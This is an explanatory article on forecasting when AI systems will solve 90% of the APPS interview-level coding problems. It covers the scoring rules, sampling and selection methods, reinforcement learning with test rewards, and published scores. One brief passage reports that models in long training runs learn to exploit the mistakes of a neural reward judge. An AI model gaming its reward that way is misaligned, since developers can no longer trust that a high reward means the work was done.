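# Forecasting When AI Will Pass Coding Interviews, and Whether the First Systems to Do So Will Reason in Text

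## What is an interview-level coding test, and what counts as passing it?

A coding interview, or technical interview, is a job interview in which the applicant solves programming problems. Microsoft pioneered the modern form in the 1990s, and Amazon and other large technology companies adopted it. The interviewer sets a small, self-contained puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a road network, and the applicant writes a program that solves it, typically on a whiteboard. LeetCode, a website where people practise such problems, opened in 2015 and drew about 26 million visitors a month in 2025.

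Since 2021, the usual test of AI systems on coding interview problems has been APPS, a collection that includes 3,000 test problems its makers judged to be interview level. Forecasters have treated a score of 90% on those problems as a milestone, and have asked when a system will reach it and whether the first to do so will reason in text. The answers depend on what the test contains and on how a 90% score is defined, and forecasters have defined it in two ways.

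### Programs, language models and benchmarks

A program is a list of instructions in a formal language such as Python. Because programs are text, the same kind of AI that writes essays can write them. This kind of AI is called a language model, which is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A neural network is essentially a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Developers train the network by having it predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and adjusting the parameters after each prediction to make the right piece slightly more probable.

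Those pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Substring" might be two tokens, "sub" and "string". To answer a request, the model runs the request's tokens through all its layers once and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One such run is called a forward pass. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass, so a program of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. The pick usually involves some chance, so a model asked for the same program ten times may write ten different ones, two of which work.

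Developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as programming problems with solutions. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (their working, written as text) before they give an answer. Their developers trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

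A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can give different models the same test. Its makers often reserve some tasks for training and score models only on the rest.

### What APPS contains

Before APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard), researchers mostly tested code-writing models on narrower tasks, such as translating one programming language into another or turning a short comment into code. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test meant to be closer to what companies give job applicants, with full problems in ordinary language and answers that either work or don't. APPS problems average 293 words, compared with fewer than 15 for the descriptions in CONCODE, an older dataset.

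The team gathered 10,000 problems from public websites where programmers share puzzles, including Codeforces, AtCoder, Codewars, Kattis and LeetCode. They wrote a separate parser for each site to extract the text and formulas, dropped problems that depended on a figure, and removed duplicates by statistically comparing the problems' wording. Several student authors spent six months polishing the result. The team also collected 232,421 solutions by human programmers, averaging about 18 lines, and 131,777 test cases, each an input paired with the correct output. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The testing problems have an average of 21.2 test cases each, compared with roughly five for the training problems.

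The problems fall into three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Intended difficulty | All problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Most programmers with one or two years' experience can solve them without a complicated method | 3,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | On a par with technical interviews; may need a non-obvious method, or data arranged as a tree or network | 5,000 | 3,000 |
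| Competition | On a par with the most advanced school and university programming contests | 1,361 | 1,000 |

The label "interview" describes only difficulty. Each website had already rated its problems on its own scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues sorted those ratings into three bands. On Kattis, for example, they labelled problems rated under 3 as introductory, those between 3 and 5 as interview-level, and those above 5 as competition-level. So the 3,000 interview-level problems are contest and practice puzzles of medium difficulty, and the idea that they match what interviewers ask rests on the benchmark makers' judgement.

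Answers take one of two forms. In the call-based format, the model writes a function, which is a named piece of a program that takes in values and returns a result. The problem usually comes with starter code, typically the function's first line. For example, a problem might supply the first line of a function named "count_vowels", and the model would write the rest. The grading software then calls the function with various words and checks the numbers it returns. In the standard input format, there is generally no starter code, and the model has to write a complete program that reads lines of text and prints its answer. In their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues gave each model the problem statement, any starter code and a line naming the format, and took what it wrote next as its answer.

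### A worked problem

One problem that the paper prints in full is "even substrings". The task is to count the even substrings in a string of digits from 1 to 9. A substring is any unbroken run of characters, and it is even if the number it spells is even. For 1234 the answer is 6: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. The problem statement adds an easily missed warning that a run of digits that occurs in two different places counts twice. In 2244 all ten substrings are even, so the answer is 10, although only eight are distinct.

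The largest GPT-2 model solved this problem with the most literal method available. Its program tries every possible start and end point, turns the digits in between into a number, and adds one to a running total if that number is even. The program passed all 18 test cases.

A more experienced programmer would notice that a number is even exactly when its last digit is even. An even digit in fourth place is the end of four substrings, all of them even, so it is enough to add up the positions of the even digits. In Python that comes to seven lines:

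```
length = int(input())
digits = input()
total = 0
for position in range(length):
    if int(digits[position]) % 2 == 0:
        total = total + position + 1
print(total)
```

The first two lines read the length of the string and then the string itself. The loop visits each digit, and the part with the percent sign checks that dividing the digit by two leaves no remainder. The code adds 1 because Python counts positions from zero. On a string of 10,000 digits, this program makes 10,000 checks, while the literal method makes about 50 million. An interviewer might well press for the faster version. The APPS scores depend only on the test cases, and GPT-2's program passed them all.

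### From test cases to a score

The test runs the program instead of comparing its text with a known solution because there are many ways to write a correct program, and one wrong character can break a program that looks right. Hendrycks and colleagues tried comparing text using BLEU, a measure of word overlap used in machine translation research. On the interview-level problems, the smallest GPT-2 model scored 29.7 on BLEU and GPT-Neo, a model more than twenty times its size, scored 29.1, even though GPT-Neo solved more of the problems.

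They turned the test results into two scores. Let $N$ be the number of problems and $T_i$ the number of test cases for problem $i$. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's program for problem $i$ gives the right output on test case $j$, and 0 if it does not. The test case average is the share of tests that a program passes, averaged over all the problems:

$$\text{test case average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} r_{ij}\right)$$

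Strict accuracy gives credit only for programs that pass every one of their tests:

$$\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{T_i} r_{ij}\right)$$

The difference is that a product replaces the inner average. The product of twenty-one values, each either one or zero, is one if they are all ones and zero otherwise.

Suppose a model overlooks the warning about repeated digits, and only one of 21 test cases contains a repeat that matters. Its program passes the other 20 tests, so it scores 20/21, or 95%, on the test case average but zero on strict accuracy. If the model failed one test in 21 on each of the 3,000 interview-level problems, its test case average would be 95% and its strict accuracy would be 0%.

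Hendrycks and colleagues included the softer score, the test case average, because the models of 2021 fully solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems, so strict accuracy alone could have hidden real improvement. They suggested that later researchers might use only strict accuracy once models became good enough. The forecasters' milestone also uses strict accuracy, but it is closer to the test case average than the example might suggest. With 21 tests per problem, a strict accuracy of 90% implies a test case average between 90% (if the failing programs fail every test) and about 99.5% (if each of them fails just one).

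### One answer or several

Since a model can write a different program each time, its score also depends on how many tries it gets. Top-1 accuracy, which many researchers write as pass@1, counts a single answer per problem. Top-5 accuracy counts a problem as solved if any of five answers passes. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling a larger number of answers, $n$, counting the $m$ correct ones, and working out how often a random choice of $k$ answers out of the $n$ would include at least one that is correct:

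$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance of choosing $k$ answers that are all wrong. Take the model that wrote ten programs of which two worked. Its pass@1 on that problem is 20%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. To get a figure for a whole benchmark, researchers average over the problems. (The five answers behind the top-5 scores in the APPS paper came from beam search, a procedure that keeps track of the five most probable texts instead of sampling at random. Those scores are close to pass@5 in spirit, but they are not quite the same quantity.)

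Allowing more attempts can raise a score substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, which solved about 4% of the introductory problems with one attempt at each and 25% with a thousand.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k generated programs is correct, and a benchmark uses test cases to identify the correct one. Someone with a thousand candidate programs and no answer key would still have to choose one, because an interviewer will not read them all. Top-1 accuracy, which scores a single answer per problem, is therefore the natural measure for a forecast about interviews.

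### Two rules for 90%

The older of the two rules comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked users when the first AI able to handle a wide range of human tasks would be devised, and more than 1,800 people have entered a prediction. Manifold, where users bet play money on such questions, hosts a copy under the same title with the criteria written out.

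A single system must meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a human. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. It must do well on a question-and-answer test that covers many fields of knowledge. And it must reach "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" on the interview-level problems in APPS. The system must also be integrated, able for example to explain its reasoning on the knowledge test, so four specialist programs joined together would not qualify.

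Satisfying this condition doesn't require a public run of APPS. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough, as is a majority vote of a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. But the question requires a system to meet all four conditions at once. A system that solved the coding problems but could not build the toy car would leave the question open, so Metaculus may never rule on the coding condition separately.

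The coding clause must have been added after Barnett opened the question on 23 August 2020, because APPS didn't appear until May 2021. By the middle of 2022, people debating the meaning of "general AI" online were quoting the clause in its present wording, so the edit dates from the year or so after the APPS paper came out. Predictions from the question's first nine months were therefore not about an APPS score. Barnett later called the whole definition out of date and wrote a new question that relies on a more demanding Turing test and has no coding condition.

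Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the second rule for his Manifold market, *Will the first AI to achieve 90% accuracy at interview APPS problems*. He refers to "hard APPS problems" but specifies the interview level, which excludes the harder competition problems. To qualify, an AI system must interact with APPS "like a human would" and solve 90% of the problems with its first submission for each. It may use any tool that doesn't need the internet or a human.

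Roger's market also covers whether the first system to do this will "primarily use text", which roughly means that it thinks at length before it answers and repeatedly puts its thinking into words a person could read.

Under both rules, a system gets one graded answer per problem. Roger's wording allows the system to use tools before giving that answer, but the Metaculus clause does not mention them. The clause takes its measure from the APPS paper, where models wrote each program straight from the problem statement and could not test it. On a narrow reading, then, the model's first draft is its answer. On a generous reading, its answer is whatever the system finally submits, however it got there.

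In practice, Roger's rule lets a model run its code before submitting it, as programmers routinely do. Suppose a model misses the warning in the even-substrings problem and writes a program that counts each distinct substring once. It has already failed on the narrow reading, but under Roger's rule it can still test the program and correct it. If the problem statement gives 2244 as an example, with 10 as the correct answer, the program will print 8, and the model can find the misreading and fix it. If the examples don't reveal the error, the model can write a second program that is slow but obviously right, run both on a few hundred random inputs, and look for differences in their output.

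It can also write a hundred candidate programs, discard those that crash or fail the examples, and submit one from the largest group that give the same outputs, which still counts as a first submission. This can close part of the gap between pass@1 and pass@100 without using the benchmark's tests, so a model whose single drafts score well below 90% might still qualify under Roger's rule. The system may not search the web for the solution, ask a person, or try again after a submission fails.

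A score of 90% from single drafts would therefore meet both rules. If the system ran its code first, the same score would clearly meet Roger's rule, but the panel might disagree about whether it met the Metaculus rule.

The rules are also unclear on some smaller points. Both refer to the interview-level problems "found in" APPS, which number 5,000 if the training half is included. Researchers normally report scores on the 3,000 test problems, where 90% means 2,700 working programs. Roger also requires a "correct" program, while the Metaculus clause requires "strict accuracy". The two are equivalent if the tests are thorough, but some APPS problems have only two test cases, and a wrong program can pass both.

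## How did scores rise from near zero?

In 2021, no model came close to meeting either rule. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed each model one answer per problem. GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 17 of the 3,000 interview-level problems (0.57%), 3.9% of the introductory problems, and none of the competition ones. The largest GPT-2 solved 0.70% of the interview-level problems. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, solved only one, and the team thought it might have memorised the solution or made a lucky guess.

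GPT-3's size did not make up for its lack of fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on the training half of APPS but gave GPT-3 only two worked examples before each problem. Syntax errors, which stop Python from running a program at all, appeared in about 59% of GPT-3's answers to the introductory problems and about 3% of GPT-Neo's.

Even GPT-Neo's few successes were partly luck. Eighteen of its programs passed on problems with only two or three test cases, but the team checked them by hand and found that nine were wrong.

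Scores first rose because researchers let models try each problem many times, which makes the published numbers easy to misread. One early model's score was 26 times as high with a thousand answers per problem as with one.

### Training on code

That model was OpenAI's Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The models still learned to predict the next token.

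This helped a lot on simple problems. The team wrote HumanEval by hand, a set of 164 short problems in which a model completes one function from a description. With one answer per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them, and GPT-3 solved none.

Codex solved 0.14% of the interview-level APPS problems, or about four, with one answer each. GPT-Neo had solved more. The comparison is a little unfair to Codex, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned it on APPS. Codex was given one example of input and output as a formatting hint. Most APPS problems ask for a complete program, while its training data had inclined it to write single functions. OpenAI also used a randomness setting better suited to many attempts than to one.

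Codex also had a deeper weakness in combining steps. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple operations on a string, such as "convert to lowercase" and "remove every third character". Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. A model with this weakness will rarely solve an interview problem, which requires getting several steps right.

Codex's interview-level score rose with more attempts per problem, to 0.51% with five, 2.04% with a hundred and 3.70% with a thousand. The last score would have been 7.94% if the team had also counted programs that gave no wrong output but ran past the three-second limit on some test. So on more than half of the problems where Codex found a workable method, its programs were too slow.

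### Why a thousand attempts look so much better than one

The usual formula for pass@k comes from the Codex paper. Chen and colleagues preferred it to drawing k programs and checking whether any works, because that result varies a lot from one draw to the next.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs for a problem and two of them work. Its pass@1 is 2/2,000, or 0.1%. Its pass@1000 is

$$1-\frac{\binom{1998}{1000}}{\binom{2000}{1000}} = 1-\frac{1000\times 999}{2000\times 1999}\approx 75\%$$

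Each working program has an even chance of being left out when someone picks half of the 2,000, so the chance of missing both is about a quarter. If the model did equally well on every problem in a benchmark, it would have a top-1 score of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of 75%. (A tempting shortcut is to put 0.1% into the expression $1-(1-p)^{k}$, which gives 63%. Chen and colleagues rejected it as biased. Over many repeats of the experiment, it comes out too low on average.)

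Real models' successes are less evenly spread across problems than this. Dividing Codex's 0.14% by its 3.70% suggests that roughly one program in 26 worked on the interview problems it could solve at all in a thousand tries. None worked on the other 96% of problems, so more attempts could not help there. On the solvable problems, finding the right program without seeing the hidden tests could raise the score a lot.

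### Choosing among many programs

APPS problem statements typically include a few examples of input and output that a system can test its programs on. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed any of three examples, and submitted one of the rest for grading. This raised the interview-level score from 0.14% to 2.64%. Perfect selection from the 1,000 programs would have scored 3.70%.

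DeepMind's AlphaCode did the same thing on a far larger scale. As Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe it, the full system works as follows:

1. It writes up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. To make them differ, it adds randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings to the problem statement.
2. It runs them on the examples in the statement and discards those that fail, which removes about 99%. Thousands can still remain.
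3. A second model, trained for the purpose, invents further inputs. The system runs the surviving programs on these and groups together those that give the same outputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The grouping helps because correct programs all behave alike and so tend to form large groups, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. The invented inputs don't need known answers, since the system only checks whether the programs agree.

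Raising scores by sampling more programs takes rapidly increasing amounts of computation. On DeepMind's own set of contest problems, the largest model, without the grouping step, solved 16.9% with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, 23.9% from 10,000, 28.2% from 100,000 and 31.8% from a million. If each further tenfold increase added as much as the last, reaching 90% would take about sixteen more tenfold increases.

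Li and colleagues could not run the full system on APPS, which lacks some of the information the system needs. They fine-tuned a small version with about a billion parameters and left out the grouping. With five submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, this version solved 5.63% of the interview-level problems. With five chosen from 50,000, it solved 20.4% of the introductory problems, 9.66% of the interview-level problems and 7.75% of the competition problems. These are all best-of-five scores, so they would not count under either forecasting rule.

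Filtering depends on having examples to run. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft project, removed the examples from the problem statements and had the model write its own tests. The prompt contained the problem, an empty function, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word "assert", which begins a Python test. The model then continued the text with plausible pairs of inputs and outputs.

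Some of those tests are wrong, so CodeT scores programs and tests together. It runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. Suppose two programs pass the same three tests and a third program passes four. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT submits one of the pair.

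The Microsoft team used code-davinci-002, a later and stronger version of Codex. With a single answer per problem and no selection, it solved 27.2% of the introductory problems, 5.1% of the interview problems and 1.8% of the competition problems. Using CodeT to choose one of 50 programs for each problem raised these rates to 34.6%, 8.1% and 2.2%.

The three-point gain on interview-level problems is modest, since at least one of the 50 programs was right on 23.0% of them. CodeT achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain. One likely reason is that programs and tests can contain the same mistake. If a model misses the warning about repeats in the even-substrings problem, it will write programs that print 8 for 2244 and tests that expect 8, so the wrong programs will pass.

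Both ideas have lasted. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, and *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) combines mass sampling and grouping with a much stronger model.

### Test results as a reward

AlphaCode and CodeT run the programs they generate after training, to choose among them. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) also used the results of running programs to train the model. They argued that training a model only to imitate human solutions gives it no feedback on whether its own programs work.

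They began with a 770-million-parameter model and fine-tuned it on the human solutions in APPS. Then it wrote programs for the training problems, and each program earned a reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when it runs | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Training subtracts a baseline from this reward: the reward for the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. If the baseline program crashes (−0.6) and a new one runs but gives a wrong answer (−0.3), the new one gets a net reward of +0.3, so the model learns to prefer it to the crash.

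A single misplaced space can break a Python program, so penalizing every token equally makes little sense. Le and colleagues trained a second, smaller network, the critic, to predict the outcome from the problem and the program. The critic's estimate at each token determines how much of the net reward or penalty that token receives.

Given one attempt per problem, CodeRL solved 7.08% of the introductory problems, 1.86% of the interview problems and 0.75% of the competition problems. A fine-tuned GPT-J almost eight times its size solved 1.00% of the interview problems. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the difference, because Le and colleagues had also improved the model's earlier training on code.

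CodeRL also uses the critic when it answers a problem. If some programs pass the example tests, the critic selects promising opening sections and the model rewrites the rest. If none pass, a repair model revises the best failures using their error messages. With 1,000 programs per problem and five submissions, the system solved 9.53% of the interview problems, almost exactly what AlphaCode's small version had achieved with 50,000 programs per problem.

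These are the main interview-level results from the period, in order of how many programs the researchers graded per problem:

| Date | System and method | Programs written | Programs graded | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | GPT-3, two worked examples | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| May 2021 | GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on APPS | 1 | 1 | 0.57% |
| July 2021 | Codex, trained on code | 1 | 1 | 0.14% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, rewarded for passing tests | 1 | 1 | 1.86% |
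| July 2022 | code-davinci-002, trained on code | 1 | 1 | 5.1% |
| July 2021 | Codex, filtered by examples | 1,000 | 1 | 2.64% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, filtered by examples | 1,000 | 1 | 6.78% |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 with CodeT | 50 | 1 | 8.1% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, filtered by examples | 1,000 | 5 | 9.53% |
| March 2022 | AlphaCode (small version), filtered by examples | 50,000 | 5 | 9.66% |
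| July 2022 | code-davinci-002, no selection | 50 | 50 | 23.0% |
| July 2021 | Codex, no selection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.70% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, no selection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.67% |

The biggest single-answer improvement in the table came from a better model. Code-davinci-002 scored 5.1% with no fine-tuning on APPS and no examples in the problem statements, compared with 0.14% for the first Codex a year earlier. Selection methods then multiplied the underlying model's score, but by mid-2022 the best score with one graded answer was still 8.1%.

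### Planning and debugging

Another approach kept the model unchanged and built a procedure around it. In *Parsel*, Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022) wrote that "each new token is a new chance to break the program," and they wanted models to build programs out of parts, as people do.

In Parsel, GPT-3 first describes a solution in words. Codex turns the description into an outline of the functions the program needs and which ones call which others. Codex then writes several versions of each function, and ordinary software tries combinations of them until one passes the tests. With three functions and 16 versions of each, Codex writes only 48 short pieces of code, but the software can try 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 programs.

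Zelikman and colleagues tested Parsel only on the competition-level problems. With eight outlines per problem and 16 versions of each function, it solved 25.5%, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. A problem counted as solved if any combination passed, so the score reflects many attempts per problem. To check whether the plans alone explained the gain, they had Codex turn the same plans directly into Python. That version solved 6% of a sample of 100 problems, so the plans alone were evidently not enough.

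Islam, Ali and Parvez (2024) built MapCoder around newer chat models such as GPT-4. Its method is closer to how a person works through an interview. The model plays four roles in turn. It recalls similar problems and their solutions, writes a plan based on each one and rates its confidence in that plan, turns the plan it rated highest into code, and debugs the code if it fails the examples in the problem statement. After three failed repairs, it moves on to the next plan. MapCoder submits only one program per problem, so its scores are top-1 scores in the sense of Roger's rule.

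On 150 APPS problems drawn from all three levels, GPT-4 solved 19 (12.7%) when it wrote its program directly and 33 (22.0%) with MapCoder. MapCoder used about 19 calls to the model per problem and nearly forty times as many tokens as writing the program directly. In a separate test on HumanEval with a weaker model, removing MapCoder's debugging step lowered the score more than removing either of the other two supporting steps.

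Running the code seems to matter more than planning it. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, compared published results for the same models and found that methods that used the results of running code tended to beat methods that relied on prompting for a plan. They took each number from the paper that reported it, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. They also cite a score of roughly 70% on APPS for REx, a 2024 method that has GPT-4 repair faulty programs and selects which one to work on next. That score depends on many rounds of repair, and GPT-4's first drafts scored far lower.

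Islam and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before writing code. It solved 17 of the 150 APPS problems with this instruction and 19 without it, so written reasoning brought no measurable benefit at this stage.

### Training models to reason

That changed when developers began using reinforcement learning to train the models' reasoning itself. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was the first well-known example. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described this kind of training in detail.

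DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, each with reasoning followed by a solution. When the solution was a program, software ran it on test cases. The model was rewarded for correct solutions and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but not for the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not show this first version, R1-Zero, any human examples of how to reason.

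The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose four of 16 programs pass and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in the successful answers, including the reasoning, somewhat more probable, and every token in the failures somewhat less probable. It also limits the size of each change so that a few lucky answers don't alter the model too much.

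If all 16 answers fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. With a model like GPT-Neo, this would have happened for nearly every group of answers to interview-level problems. CodeRL had partly avoided this by scoring some failures higher than others and by also training on human solutions. By 2025, the starting models were good enough to succeed sometimes without either method.

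DeepSeek also did not use a critic or any other neural network to judge the reasoning. It had found that models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes in long training runs. Test cases are harder to exploit, which makes programming problems unusually good training material.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer over 10,400 rounds of training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest, with one answer per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens late in training, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

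R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the main release, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy.

OpenAI describes a similar change in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its researchers tested models on recent contests from Codeforces, one of the sites that supplied APPS problems. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, outperformed 11% of human competitors, while o1 outperformed 89%.

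Interview-style problems probably benefit so much from a chain of thought because the hard part is usually finding the method. A model that starts writing code at once has to choose its method in the first few lines. In the even-substrings problem, it has to commit to the literal approach or the fast one in its first loop, before it has written anything about last digits. A chain of thought lets the model work out the method first. It also lets the model work out why its third idea fails and use that in its fourth, which it can't do across separate samples because each one starts from scratch.

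Long reasoning also replaced parts of the older pipelines. For a programming olympiad in 2024, OpenAI built a version of o1 with a selection system like AlphaCode's. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs on invented inputs, and ranked the groups using a scoring formula tuned on earlier olympiads. The next model, o3, scored almost twice as many points on the same problems without that system. But o3 had also had more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection system would have helped it. OpenAI still drew about a thousand answers per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

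But o3 was already doing much of the checking itself within a single answer. When a solution was hard to verify, it often compared the solution's output with that of a slow but simple program on random inputs, a strategy nobody had programmed into it. This is the kind of check that Roger's rule allows.

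## Has any system reached 90% on the APPS interview problems?

No published result shows a system at 90%. The highest interview-level score found from 2025 or 2026 is 80.4%, by a model released in 2024 on a sample of about 46 problems. Literature searches found no run of a frontier reasoning model on all 3,000 problems, so there is only indirect evidence about whether o3 or any later model has reached 90%. The answer also depends on the tests, because faulty ones can make 90% easier to reach or impossible.

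### The published scores

In the best full run, GPT-4o solved 55.6% of the interview problems, 78.5% of the introductory problems and 31.5% of the competition problems. *MoTCoder* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023; revised in 2025 to include newer models) reports this result. Li, Chen and colleagues graded each model's raw answer, without first filtering out programs that failed the examples in the problem statement.

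The overall score indicates that they used the whole test set. It matches the average of the three levels only if the interview level counts three times, as it should with 3,000 problems against 1,000 at each of the other levels:

$$\frac{78.53+3\times 55.57+31.46}{5}=55.34$$

The team also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to break its programs into small functions. It solved 44.5% of the interview problems, compared with 38.6% without this training. Some of the training data came from the training half of APPS.

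The results table in *MoTCoder* seems to mix two measures. GPT-Neo's 9.85% on the interview level is its test case average, not its strict accuracy. The GPT-4o figure is probably strict accuracy, since the paper defines its measure as the share of problems solved. If it is a test case average instead, GPT-4o's strict accuracy was even lower.

GPT-4o does much better when it can run its code. Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *SEMAG*, put it inside a procedure with four stages and stopped as soon as a program passed the examples in the problem statement:

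1. The model writes a program directly.
2. If that fails, it writes a plan, checks the plan by working through the examples, and programs again.
3. If that fails too, it records the values of the program's variables as it runs, explains what went wrong and rewrites the code, several times if necessary.
4. When the repairs stall, several copies of the model propose alternatives and another copy chooses among them.

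GPT-4o solved 47.5% of 139 APPS problems from all three levels when it answered directly, and 67.6% when it used the full procedure. Fifty-seven of the problems reached the fourth stage. With the full procedure, GPT-4o solved 80.4% of the interview-level problems.

Roger's rule allows this kind of system, but the sample is very small. If the 139 problems are split evenly across the levels, about 46 are interview-level, and 37 out of 46 is 80.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then be about 67% to 89%.

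| System | Interview problems | Runs code before answering | Trained on APPS | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 32-billion-parameter model, before MoTCoder training | 3,000 | No | Not disclosed | 38.6% |
| The same model after MoTCoder training | 3,000 | No | Yes, on the training half | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3,000 | No | Not disclosed | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o with SEMAG | About 46 | Yes, on the examples | Not disclosed | 80.4% |

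All four scores count one graded answer per problem. Two other results fall within the same range. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports 77.5% on interview problems for GPT-4o working as a group of agents. Pujar and colleagues' survey, updated in December 2025, lists 55.0% for GPT-4 with *CodeChain* (2023), which has the model revise its programs by reusing the most promising parts of earlier ones.

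Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the underlying model is the same. In *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o searched through a tree of possible programs, writing tests and repairing faults as it went, and solved 41.3% of the paper's APPS problems. GPT-4o's first answers, without this search, scored higher in both of the papers above (47.5% and 55.3% over all levels). The search presumably didn't make GPT-4o worse, since it beat the other methods that Wei and colleagues tried under the same conditions. More likely, the mix of problems was different or the grader was stricter. If those differences can move a score by 14 points, a score on a subset can't show whether a system has reached 90% on the full set.

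Some subsets are not random. *NL-Debugging* (2025), for example, uses the first 100 problems at each level, which could skew the results if neighbouring problems come from the same website.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists a pass@1 of 91.2% for "APPS". The entry doesn't specify a difficulty level, and no known paper reports that score on the 3,000 interview problems. The same page lists Codex's 2.64% from 2021 as the best result for "APPS Interview", so it is not a reliable guide to the record.

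### Why the newest models are missing

Researchers still use APPS. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a September paper on training groups of cooperating models, includes it among its six benchmarks. *AgentConductor* (2026) reports 58.8% across all APPS difficulty levels.

Academic papers mostly use APPS to compare procedures, which only requires using the same model for every procedure. Peng and colleagues kept GPT-4o to compare SEMAG with earlier methods that used it. Cost probably matters too, since procedures like MapCoder call the model many times for each problem. So papers published in 2026 report scores for a model from May 2024.

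The companies that build frontier models could easily run the full test. OpenAI and DeepMind reported APPS scores in 2021 and 2022, and neither appears to have explained why it stopped. They probably stopped because a better test became available. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, so researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data was collected. APPS has had the same problems since 2021, all from public websites, so a high score may partly reflect the presence of those problems in the training data. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counts 56 uses of the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, almost as many as the 57 for SWE-bench, a well-known test of repairing real software.

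A company with a model that scores well on LiveCodeBench has little to gain from publishing an APPS score. It would also have to explain its model's failures, some of which would come from flaws in the benchmark.

### Wrong programs that pass

A false positive is a wrong program that passes every test. Careful manual checks have given APPS conflicting reputations, one for having very few false positives and one for having a great many.

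In their hand check of GPT-Neo's successes, Hendrycks and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 programs that had passed on two-test problems were wrong. They nevertheless put the false positive rate at under 1%:

$$\frac{8}{890-4}=0.9\%$$

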